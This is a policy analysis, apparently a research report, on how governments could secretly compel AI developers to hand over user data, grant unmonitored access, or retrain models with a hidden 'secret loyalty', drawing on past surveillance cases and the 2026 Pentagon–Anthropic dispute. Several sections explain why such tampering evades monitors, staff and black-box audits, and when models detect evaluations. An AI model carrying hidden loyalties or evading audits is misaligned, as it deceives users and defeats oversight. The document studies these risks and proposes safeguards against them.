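| Data | Yahoo, 2007–08 | Protect America Act directives | Refused, lost in court, complied | 14 months to a redacted ruling; almost 7 years to the fuller record | Official releases | None known |
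| Data | PRISM | Protect America Act, then Section 702 | Yahoo complied after losing in court; others supplied data | At least 5 years | Contractor's leak | Unclear |
| Access | AT&T, San Francisco | Presidential authorisation without a court order | Apparently cooperated | About 3 years | Retired technician | Splitter and secure room |
| Access | Lavabit, 2013 | Criminal surveillance order and warrant | Resisted, gave up its keys, closed | About 3 months | Court unsealed records | No, the keys already existed |
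| Modification | Yahoo, 2015 | FISA order or directive (disputed) | Complied | About 17 months | Former employees | Email scanner, or a major change to old ones |
| Modification | Apple, 2025 | Technical capability notice | Withdrew the feature in Britain and sued | A few weeks; 22 months to official confirmation | Press reports | A redesign, if it had kept the feature |

The Yahoo scanner is the closest case in practice to a modification demand, because engineers secretly altered a working service at an agency's request and hid the change from colleagues. The Apple notice is closest in law, since it rests on an explicit power to make a company change its product. AT&T installed equipment that copied traffic but did not change the service. No state in the six cases made a company's product give its users false or slanted information, which a secret loyalty would involve.

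No company openly revealed the demand before someone else did, although Lavabit's closure was a strong hint. Gag rules seem to work well on companies. They worked less well on individuals, such as Mark Klein, Snowden and Yahoo's former employees, and secrecy also ended when courts or governments released records. Outsiders didn't uncover any of the six cases by examining the service. Yahoo Mail users saw no sign of it, and British iCloud users could see that a feature had gone but not why.

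### What the missing cases would show

These cases can't show whether large secret programmes become public within a few years, because the list includes only those that did become public. The public evidence would be the same if officials had made six such demands, all now known, or sixty, with 54 still secret.

The times to disclosure are misleading for a similar reason. The known delays are probably shorter than the typical one, because a demand from 2015 that takes 20 years to emerge won't appear in any table until 2035. PRISM, for example, might have stayed secret for much longer if one contractor hadn't copied a large number of documents.

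The share of orders that stay secret is easier to estimate for routine data demands, because the government publishes totals. The FBI issues thousands of national security letters a year, and companies have published only a small number of them, so nearly all routine orders evidently stay secret. No similar total exists for unusual demands, such as an order to build a scanner.

Unusual demands may well leak more often, because they require more people and are more likely to upset someone. Several former Yahoo employees thought the company could have won in court, and some were angry that it hadn't tried. Martin recalls that in 2018 technical staff at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued that the details of any scheme for access to encrypted services would probably become public anyway. This suggests that a big change to a popular product would be hard to hide, though it isn't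 enough to calculate the odds of a leak.

### Why a model could be easier to change in secret

Yahoo's scanner involved at least the chief executive, the general counsel, several email engineers and, by accident, the security team. Reuters had four sources for its report on the scanner. Larkfield might need fewer people if AI agents did most of its training and testing. An executive and one engineer might then be able to prepare a private copy of the model that doesn't refuse requests. No other employee would be working close enough to notice, as Mark Klein was when he did routine maintenance beside a locked room at AT&T.

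A changed model could also leave less for colleagues to find than a wiretap would. Yahoo's security team came across a program it hadn't approved, but a secret loyalty adds no program because training spreads it across the model's weights. Every training run changes those weights, so an engineer comparing two versions would see billions of altered numbers whether or not one had a hidden loyalty. A wiretap also has to keep copying messages and sending or storing them somewhere, which can show up in network logs, while a model that slants its answers doesn't have to send anything to the agency.

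But training leaves traces that a wiretap doesn't. Larkfield would have the examples it used to teach the loyalty, records of the computing time, and saved copies of the model from different stages. An executive could delete some of these, though a large unexplained gap might attract attention. Larkfield would also release the finished model to the public, so users could question it for as long as it was available, whereas AT&T's customers could never inspect Room 641A.

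Someone who noticed a problem might get no further than Yahoo's security team, which found the scanner, understood that it was dangerous and stopped pursuing the matter once it learned who had approved it. A researcher at Larkfield who reported strange behaviour might be told that the chief executive knew about it and wanted no further questions.

No case of a state secretly compelling a developer to modify an AI model is publicly known, but that is weak evidence that none has occurred in the last two years. If an agency gave Larkfield such an order in early 2025 and it stayed secret for as long as PRISM did, the public would find out in 2030 at the earliest.

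## Pressure that works without a secret order

As far as outsiders can tell, the US government got most of what it wanted from AI developers in 2026 without a secret order. It rewrote its contracts, punished a company that rejected the new terms, and invited developers to share new models early. This record supports the view that governments seldom need to compel help, though the record fits some of the demands on Larkfield much better than others.

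### "Any lawful use"

The Pentagon began with its purchasing rules. The January strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026) required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes Hegseth's demand for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications."

The new language lets the Pentagon use the company's AI for anything the law allows. The law therefore replaces the company's usage policy as the limit, and in practice that means the government's interpretation of the law. Defense One (2026) explained that a military use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard the department applies to force in general, not a higher one written for AI.

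Suppose Larkfield's policy bars customers from tracking people without their consent, and an agency wants the model to profile protest organisers from location data the agency has bought. Under the old contract, this would break the policy, and Larkfield could end the service if it found out. Under the new one, Larkfield would have to show that the agency was breaking the law. The agency's lawyers would already have decided that it wasn't, perhaps in a classified opinion, and only the agency would know exactly what it had done with the data.

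The limit can also change after Larkfield signs. If a president authorised a new kind of surveillance by executive order, or government lawyers reinterpreted an old statute to allow one, the agency could use the model for that surveillance under the same contract.

These terms govern what the customer may do, but a model can still refuse a lawful request because of its training. The January memorandum dealt with that separately. It ruled out models with ideological "tuning" and gave officials 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for what the department buys. A developer that wants the department's business then has a commercial reason to retrain its model, even without an order.

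Several of the largest developers accepted the new terms. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements to deploy AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, with Oracle joining a few hours later. According to a New York Times story in the Miami Herald, the Pentagon said the companies had agreed to "any lawful use". DW quotes a department statement with the wording "lawful operational use" instead.

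The two phrases may mean the same thing, and neither shows what a particular contract contains. OpenAI, for instance, says its agreement also bars mass domestic surveillance. The administration did publicize the deals themselves. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a June fact sheet about a directive on national security AI, lists them among steps toward American dominance in the field.

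### The price of refusing

Anthropic had been supplying the Pentagon under usage restrictions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon granted the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

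Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft clauses for three months. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24, which also included the Defense Production Act threat, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to comply. The company publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor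 could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

Anthropic estimated that the full sanctions would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. Fines under the Defense Production Act, the statute that would compel a company to help, are tiny by comparison, so a company has much more to lose from exclusion than from breaking that law.

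### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the department exclude a supplier. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the same risk from "any person" and adds the word "manipulate". Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief that these are different authorities. Congress required challenges under the 2018 law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one there and one in California.

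The California judge, Rita Lin, provisionally blocked the sanctions in March and on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond before imposing the sanctions. She read section 3252 as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", which do not include a supplier's open insistence on contract terms.

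The government's case rested on a four-page risk assessment that Michael wrote while he was negotiating the contract. The department's own rules assigned that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government later abandoned this claim because Anthropic had shown that it can't reach a model once the department has deployed it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

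Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes much of the reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had argued that it had no remote kill switch. The two judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using an old version forever.

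They also rejected the retaliation claim. They agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. If this ruling stands, developers would keep their constitutional protection when they criticise the Pentagon but have little when they simply turn down a term. An official who wanted to punish a refusal would then have a safer case if he didn't mention the company's politics.

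Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive, like "sabotage" and the other verbs in the definition, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Her reading fits the neighbouring words better, but the majority can point out that Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary".

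The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the two rulings are compatible. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own information systems, including the parts that contractors supply. It can't bar those contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work, and the government conceded in California that Hegseth never had that authority.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. CCIA, an industry association, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On November 20, with the petition still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.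 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, every developer that sells to the Pentagon has to negotiate under the majority's reading.

### Invitations to share new models

Some cooperation involves neither a contract nor a penalty. The 30-day review in the executive order of June 2 is voluntary, so a developer can decline it without breaking any rule. But after the export controls on Anthropic's models and the commerce secretary's call to OpenAI, a developer that declines has to guess what officials might do next.

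The review is a smaller request than the access demand. It lasts a few weeks, is meant for testing, and its existence is public. But it could still act as a kind of gag, because the benchmarks will be classified and a developer that takes part may learn something about its own model that it isn't allowed to publish.

Anthropic was sharing a new model with the government well before that order, during its lawsuits. According to the California court, the company briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before releasing it to anyone outside, then gave government partners access and committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. By mid-April, news outlets were reporting that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Lin took this as evidence that the government didn't really fear sabotage. It also shows that a developer can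 be generous to officials while fighting them in court, which makes it hard to tell whether the developer is acting out of goodwill or trying to end the dispute.

### How far pressure reaches

Pressure worked in 2026 partly because the Pentagon could buy from other developers. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If every capable developer had refused, or if only one had a good enough model, he would have had to give in or compel a developer to help. Anthropic was initially the only company with a model on the classified networks, which may explain why he turned to the Defense Production Act. Legal powers therefore probably matter most when one developer is well ahead of the rest.

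A government can use contracts to get nearly everything in the access demand and also what the milder modification demand covers, a private copy with fewer refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Scientists who study diseases have good reasons to ask questions that a public chatbot should refuse, and nobody objected. A similar request from a less benign agency would look much the same to Larkfield's engineers.

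The data demand is different because Larkfield needs a legal order to protect it from lawsuits by its users, even if it wants to please the agency.

Officials would also find it hard to get a secret loyalty into the public model this way. An "any lawful use" clause covers only what the government does with its own copy, not the version Larkfield sells to everyone else. Officials could threaten to exclude Larkfield unless it made the change, and the threat might work. But they would have trouble defending that exclusion in court, because the D.C. Circuit's reasoning depends on limits a supplier places on the government's own systems. Larkfield could also publish the request.

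### What a quiet agreement hides

The public can read Michael's memo, an account of the February meeting, and the draft clauses that Amodei and Michael exchanged. These documents became public because Anthropic refused and then sued, which led the government to file its whole record on the public docket. If Anthropic had accepted the department's terms in December, outsiders would probably have learned only that one more company had joined the list announced on May 1.

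The government was also partly responsible for the publicity, and Lin concluded that it had wanted to make an example of the company. Trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment. A developer that has seen this may accept the next demand after one phone call, without an ultimatum or lawsuit. Counting public disputes would therefore overstate how often developers resist.

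Even asking questions can be risky. One of the department's reasons for the designation was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record link this to the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to the use. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, so asking a contractor was one of its few ways to learn what its model had done. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a cautious lawyer at another developer might advise staff not to ask.

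A classified agreement can also limit what employees can report as whistleblowers. If the contract allows any lawful use and the agency's lawyers have approved a particular use, an engineer who finds it appalling may have no violation to report that whistleblower laws would recognize.

Employees may still be the most likely source of a disclosure. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March. Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of those that accepted its terms. People willing to oppose the government under their own names might also object inside the company, but only if they know what their employer has agreed to.

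Outsiders can't easily judge even the agreements that companies describe in public. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, so his opinion deserves some suspicion, but someone without a clearance can't find out whether he or OpenAI is right.

### Who should decide military uses

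Many people think developers were wrong to set such limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

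The department has a serious democratic argument. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a weapon, but the public doesn't elect Anthropic's board. A company's red lines could change with its chief executive or its investors, and another developer might set limits that Anthropic's supporters would hate. Michael also said Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time to request an exception, which no commander would want to do during an attack. Amodei himself wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions."

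The courts have been receptive to this argument. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains vital AI during a war.

The argument clearly supports the government's right to choose a supplier that accepts its terms, which Anthropic never contested. It gives less support to punishing a supplier that refuses, since a contractor that declines openly and offers to help with the handover leaves the military free to act as it chooses. The argument also depends on elected officials other than the president knowing what the government is doing. Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they wouldn't work. Hegseth sent six identical notices, and Lin found that none of them included this information.

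## What company safeguards and outside checks can detect

The public learned the details of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic because the company refused and then sued. If Larkfield obeyed a demand and kept quiet, the public would find out only if someone else noticed. The table below shows what six kinds of observer would see if Larkfield were an American company and the order were classified or under a gag rule. The demand to modify a model has two rows because changing a private copy leaves very different evidence from changing the public model.

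| Demand | User screening | Company monitoring | Staff | Outside auditors | Courts | Legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data: one user's conversations | Nothing, since the agency isn't a user | Perhaps a log of the export | A lawyer and an engineer know but can't say so | Nothing | A judge approves a FISA order, or the rules for choosing targets, but sees an NSL only after a challenge | National totals |
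| Access: unmonitored use | An account they must leave alone | Computing load, but no prompts | About a dozen people know part of it | Nothing | Nothing unless Larkfield sues | Perhaps an entry in a yearly report |
| Modification: private copy without refusals | Nothing | Nothing once the agency has the copy | A small training team knows | Nothing unless the agency lends them the copy | Nothing unless Larkfield sues | Perhaps an entry in a yearly report |
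| Modification: secret loyalty in the public model | Nothing, since the users are ordinary | Odd answers, if anyone thinks to look | Trainers know, and testers might notice | The model itself, which they can test and discuss freely | Nothing unless Larkfield or a harmed user sues | Whatever staff or auditors tell them |

### Observers inside Larkfield

User screening helps least because it is designed to find bad customers. Under the data demand, the agency isn't a customer. Under the access demand, someone has to open an account for the agency, so a screener might wonder about a very large client with no history. But she couldn't ban the client, and if she knew about the order, she couldn't publish her suspicions. A private copy on the agency's own machines needs no account. Screening also wouldn't detect a secret loyalty, because the people using the altered model have done nothing wrong.

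Monitoring covers what people type and what the model answers. An engineer who exports one user's conversations doesn't use the model, so at most a security log records that he opened the database. A colleague who asks about the entry will probably hear that it was a legal request, which is true and not unusual. Under the access demand, monitoring is off for the agency. Larkfield could still see that somebody was using a lot of computing power, but not what they were using it for.

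Larkfield's classifiers for the public model are designed mainly to detect users who want help with something harmful, so they would be unlikely to flag a polite, slightly slanted answer about an election. Larkfield could build a monitor for slant, but *A research agenda for secret loyalties* points out that an attacker with access to the training process could compromise the monitor too.

Staff are better placed to detect compelled help. The lawyer and the engineer who handle the data demand know whose conversations the agency wants, though not what it will do with them. The people who handle the access demand each know part of it. The team that removes the model's refusals, or trains a loyalty into it, knows what it is making. Its members can object or resign, but they can't safely tell the public why. A tester who discovers the loyalty on her own probably has more freedom to speak than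 the colleagues who put it there.

### What developers see of government use

Larkfield's access demand would take away the company's view of what the agency does. Anthropic had already accepted something close to that by contract.

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic trains the model to behave reliably, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the second layer is only a tool that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic can't read the scores, and the tool can't block anything. Anthropic also has no technical means of enforcing the usage policy.

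Someone in the government or at a contractor can presumably read those scores. If officials misused the model, those same officials might therefore hold the best evidence of it.

Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it had no visibility into its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The government didn't dispute this in California.

A missile strike in Iran illustrates this lack of visibility. On February 28, the first day of the American attack on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 120 children. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), US Central Command was using Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir. Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them and match weapons to them. American forces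 struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, but that the use had not broken Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objected that a person who doesn't know how the model was used can't know whether a human made the decision. That seems right, because although Amodei may have been relying on the department's stated procedures, he had no way to check that anyone had followed them.

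Anthropic had voluntarily agreed to supply models to classified systems, where a developer normally can't see how its models are used. Outside investigators, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations, concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk, but identifying the weapon doesn't reveal whether a model suggested the target.

Other developers have negotiated different terms. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, while Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. If that is accurate, Google agreed by contract to much of what the milder modification demand would impose on Larkfield.

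Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal (Fortune, 2026). He complained that Google couldn't veto how the government used the model. Turner could give Google's critics a fairly specific account of the terms within days, but an engineer who learned the same facts from a classified order would risk prison for posting them.

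### What an audit of behaviour can establish

When a state demands data or access, outside auditors have nothing to examine, because neither demand changes the model they can reach. Auditors matter when a state demands a modified model. In a behavioural audit, they question the model and study its answers without seeing its weights or training data.

*AI Integrity* describes systematic political bias as the least worrying kind of tampering because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about sensitive subjects. If Larkfield's model praised the president whenever anyone mentioned an election, users would notice within days. But people disagree about what a neutral answer looks like, so officials could dismiss evidence of bias as politically motivated.

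Auditors have more trouble showing why a model behaves as it does. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and arose from the model's information about its own origins. Outsiders could demonstrate the pattern but couldn't determine whether anyone had planned it. If Larkfield's model wrote weaker code for opposition groups, an auditor could publish the error rates, but Larkfield could blame its training data, and the audit wouldn't show that an order existed.

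A clean result establishes even less, because a loyalty might appear only in narrow circumstances and an auditor doesn't know in advance which official it serves. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends comparing the model's behaviour toward a list of likely beneficiaries with its behaviour toward similar people it has no reason to favour, but warns that models can sometimes detect an evaluation. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that narrow secret loyalties were hard to detect from outside, and that checking the training data worked better.

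Access to a model's internals helps auditors find hidden behaviour. *Conflict of interest*, by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, describes an earlier experiment in which auditors looked for a hidden goal that researchers had planted. Auditors found it only when they had the weights and training data, and a team that could only query the model failed. Most outside auditors can also only query the model. According to *AI Integrity*, even full access doesn't guarantee detection, because frontier models are enormous and an attacker can design a hidden behaviour to evade the known methods.

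Larkfield also controls which model an auditor sees. It could pass an honest audit in March and serve a different version to some users in April. To rule that out, the auditor would need proof that the model on Larkfield's servers was the one she had tested.

The Pentagon's lawyers have relied on the difficulty of inspecting a model. The department's risk assessment described Claude as a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and the D.C. Circuit accepted the general worry. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Katsas's finding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". Judge Lin in California was less persuaded. She noted that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, and that the government had not explained why those tests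 would miss a hidden bias.

Neither court measured how good the tests are. But if the Pentagon can't rule out that a model is loyal to its developer, even after testing its own copy, an outsider with less access can hardly rule out that a model is loyal to the government.

### What reaches courts and legislators

Judges see the data demand earliest if it comes as a traditional FISA order, because a judge has to approve it and can refuse or narrow it. But judges rely on the government's account and have few ways to track the conversations once the agency has them.

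A court probably learns nothing about the other demands unless Larkfield sues. Someone harmed by a secret loyalty could also sue, but she would first have to suspect one, and the government could then invoke state secrecy, as it did in the lawsuits over AT&T. A judge who heard the case would have more power than any other observer in the table. He could order the agency to stop and eventually publish an opinion.

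Legislators can hold hearings, demand documents and withhold money. After the Minab strike, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the annual defence bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released the investigation, according to Amnesty International USA.

The committee at least knew what to ask for, because a ruined school is hard to hide, but nothing so visible would prompt questions about a retrained model. Members who learned of a classified order couldn't easily warn the public. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in debate, but their colleagues can discipline them, and agencies can become less willing to brief them.

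### Telling Congress and advising judges

Guariglia urged Congress to tell its members more about what the administration is doing, and to write a law governing classification, which now depends mostly on the executive's own rules. Forethought wants legislatures to build technical expertise. A duty to report orders to the intelligence committees, with a plain description of the work each company had to do, could combine these ideas.

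The FBI issues too many data demands for anyone to read each one, so a breakdown by industry would be more useful than individual reports. Demands for access or modification should be rare enough to report individually, and a committee with technical staff would understand that "technical support for a model" might mean retraining it.

The agency could still report its own order to Congress while Larkfield was under a gag. But an administration that wanted to hide the order could leave it out of its report, or tell Congress as little as Hegseth did about the Anthropic designation. Congress could guard against this by requiring the company to report the order too, and exempting that report from every gag rule. Larkfield's chief executive might still fail to send it if he shared the agency's aims, so Congress would have to give the duty to someone else as well, such as the general counsel.

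In 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended giving the surveillance court's judges access to more technical expertise. Two years later, Congress created a panel of outside advisers, which can include experts in communications technology. The remaining question is how often judges consult these experts, and for what.

Such an adviser would add little if the government sought one user's stored conversations. She would be much more useful if it asked for a search of every user's conversations, or described a hidden change to the model as "assistance". She could explain to the judge that a model can't report suspicious conversations without inspecting innocent ones. A gag order wouldn't prevent this, since she would have a clearance and speak only to the court. But an agency could avoid her by demanding access or modification under the Defense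 Production Act, because that demand would never come before that court.

### Published rules and independent tests

Forethought also wants developers to share their model specs, the documents that set out how their models should behave. Suppose Larkfield's spec promises that the model will not secretly favour any official and that no government customer will get an unmonitored version. The first promise covers the secret loyalty and the second the access demand. Another could cover private copies. Larkfield could promise little about data beyond obeying lawful orders.

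Employees can cite published rules when they object. If a company secretly changes its model to break those rules, the published text also becomes a false public statement, which some executives would be reluctant to make. But a dishonest chief executive could change the model without changing the text. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* distinguishes loyalties that a developer writes into its spec, which public scrutiny may deal with, from secret ones, which are built to evade it.

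So someone has to test the model against the rules. Dillingham and colleagues, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argue that the wrong people now do this. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the National Security Agency and other agencies' own testers have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but no such reason to look for loyalty to the executive branch, which they belong to. That branch also awards the developers' contracts and controls their export licences. A company might bias its model without being asked, hoping to please the people who approve its products.

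They want Congress to set up its own technical team, perhaps by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised legislators until 1995. The team would have legal authority to test the models that the government uses and the commercial models that most offices rely on. It would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. Until then, they want independent researchers to audit the commercial models.

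This proposal addresses the conflict of interest well and would cover both versions of the modification demand. The private copy is harder to cover because an administration could classify the programme and dispute the team's right to see it. A gag rule can't stop anyone from questioning a public model, but it could stop Larkfield from handing over the training data, which an auditor badly needs. The proposal would not help with the data demand and would reveal little about how an agency used an unmodified model.

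Dillingham and colleagues also hope that audits could deter officials from making such demands, since a company under pressure could tell them that auditors would detect any hidden objective. Officials might not believe this, because auditors do poorly without access to the model's weights and training data. The claim would be more credible if auditors had that access.

### Records, approvals and chips

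*AI Integrity* recommends training records that nobody can secretly change. Larkfield would save copies of the model during training, log every change to the data, and keep the log on storage that allows new entries but no edits. It would also compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does. An investigator could later compare the hashes and see when training departed from the approved plan.

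These records would help most against a secret loyalty in the public model, because they preserve the training data, where an auditor has the best chance of finding it. They would also show a private copy branching off, if Larkfield made it on its usual systems. A similar log could cover actions outside training by recording who exported a user's conversations or exempted a customer from monitoring.

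A gag could keep the records closed for years, but the evidence would still exist when the gag ended. A hostile chief executive could get around the records by retraining the model on separate machines, or by giving the agency the weights and letting it do the retraining. Depositing the fingerprints with an outside party would make it harder to alter the history afterwards, without revealing anything about the data.

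Saving everything at each training step would create major storage problems, and training runs don't repeat exactly, so an investigator can't simply rerun one and compare the results. *AI Integrity* concedes that many of its security measures would slow developers down enough to discourage adoption.

Multi-person approval requires fewer resources. Under the same proposal, Larkfield could not change a dataset or release a model on one person's authority, and an independent reviewer would check that the released model matched the approved one. Executives need particular attention because they can often override security controls and describe unusual access as a business need. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore proposes applying the same restrictions to them as to everyone else.

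At Yahoo, the chief executive and the general counsel arranged the email scanner without telling the security team. Under a rule requiring the head of security's signature, he would at least have seen the decision before the engineers built anything. At Larkfield, the same rule could apply to exports of conversations, exemptions from monitoring and every new version of a model.

Requiring three signatures would stop a rogue official or an overeager executive more reliably than it would stop a valid order. If the law requires Larkfield to comply, three signatories have no more right to refuse than one. The agency could also insist that only people with clearances sign, and then choose whom to clear. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a stronger form of approval for a government-run AI project, in which Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block new training runs. The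 board could refuse a president, though the president could then replace its members.

Hardware could make some of these checks automatic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would produce trustworthy reports about their work, such as how much computing a training run used, what data went into it, and where a model was in use. Auditors might also be able to evaluate a model without receiving its weights.

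For Larkfield, this could reveal an undeclared retraining run and confirm that the public model was the one that passed its audit. It might also show that a large deployment existed under the access demand, but not what the agency asked the model. Copying a user's conversations involves no AI computation, so the chips would record nothing about the data demand.

The main attraction is that a chip can send a report even when employees are under a gag order. But O'Gara and colleagues mostly expect governments or auditors to receive the reports, and an agency that wanted to hide its own order could classify what it received. It could also do the work on older chips without the feature, or tamper with newer ones. The researchers acknowledge that the protection might have to withstand attacks by states, and that badly designed reporting could help governments watch people. They drew on a workshop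 from August 2024 and present much of the engineering as unsolved.

*AI Integrity* has a similar mismatch. It calls for teams from the intelligence agencies to test developers' defences. Those teams know more than almost anyone about how foreign spies break in, but if one of their own agencies later wanted a model changed, it would already know where Larkfield's defences were weak.

### A way for staff to object

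Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for technical staff that must resolve complaints as well as record them. Someone else would represent the employee, so managers need not learn the employee's name. She also suggests loosening the legal test for protection, so that an employee would need only a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely, instead of having to show a "substantial and specific danger".

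She designed this for a government project, but a developer could use much of it. The engineer who exports conversations would gain little, because he doesn't know enough to tell a spy case from a political favour. The engineer who exempts the agency from monitoring could ask an independent representative to find out whether anyone had checked the order. The channel would help most with modification, because the people doing that work can see what is wrong with what they are asked to do.

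Congress would have to allow people under a gag order to complain to someone with a security clearance and the power to act. An inspector general might be suitable, but a president can dismiss one, so the intelligence committees should probably receive the complaint as well. Anonymity is also harder to protect than the proposal suggests. If only four people at Larkfield know about a retraining run, the chief executive can quickly work out who complained.

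### Whether openness would expose real operations

Security officials would object to several of these proposals, with some reason. A report that an agency had obtained a private model for studying explosives might reveal to a terrorist group what investigators could now do. Details of a developer's defences can also help attackers. *AI Integrity* itself recommends keeping the software that filters training data secret, since someone who knows how it works can prepare data that gets past it.

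Much of this objection is about publication, but the strongest proposals call for confidential reports to legislators, judges or cleared auditors. A committee can learn that an agency ordered a model that does not refuse requests and still keep the targets secret. Each new reader adds some risk of a leak, but intelligence committees already receive information far more sensitive than a list of modified models.

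Disclosure can also be limited to the kind of work a developer was ordered to do. In November 2026, the British tribunal ruled that it could confirm Apple had received a notice, but it kept the contents secret. An American agency could disclose that it had ordered changes to a model without naming the investigation. If a small developer is ordered to hand over data, disclosing even the kind of order may reveal too much, because a foreign spy who uses the developer's service might guess that he was the target. Delaying disclosure by a few years would solve this problem in most cases.

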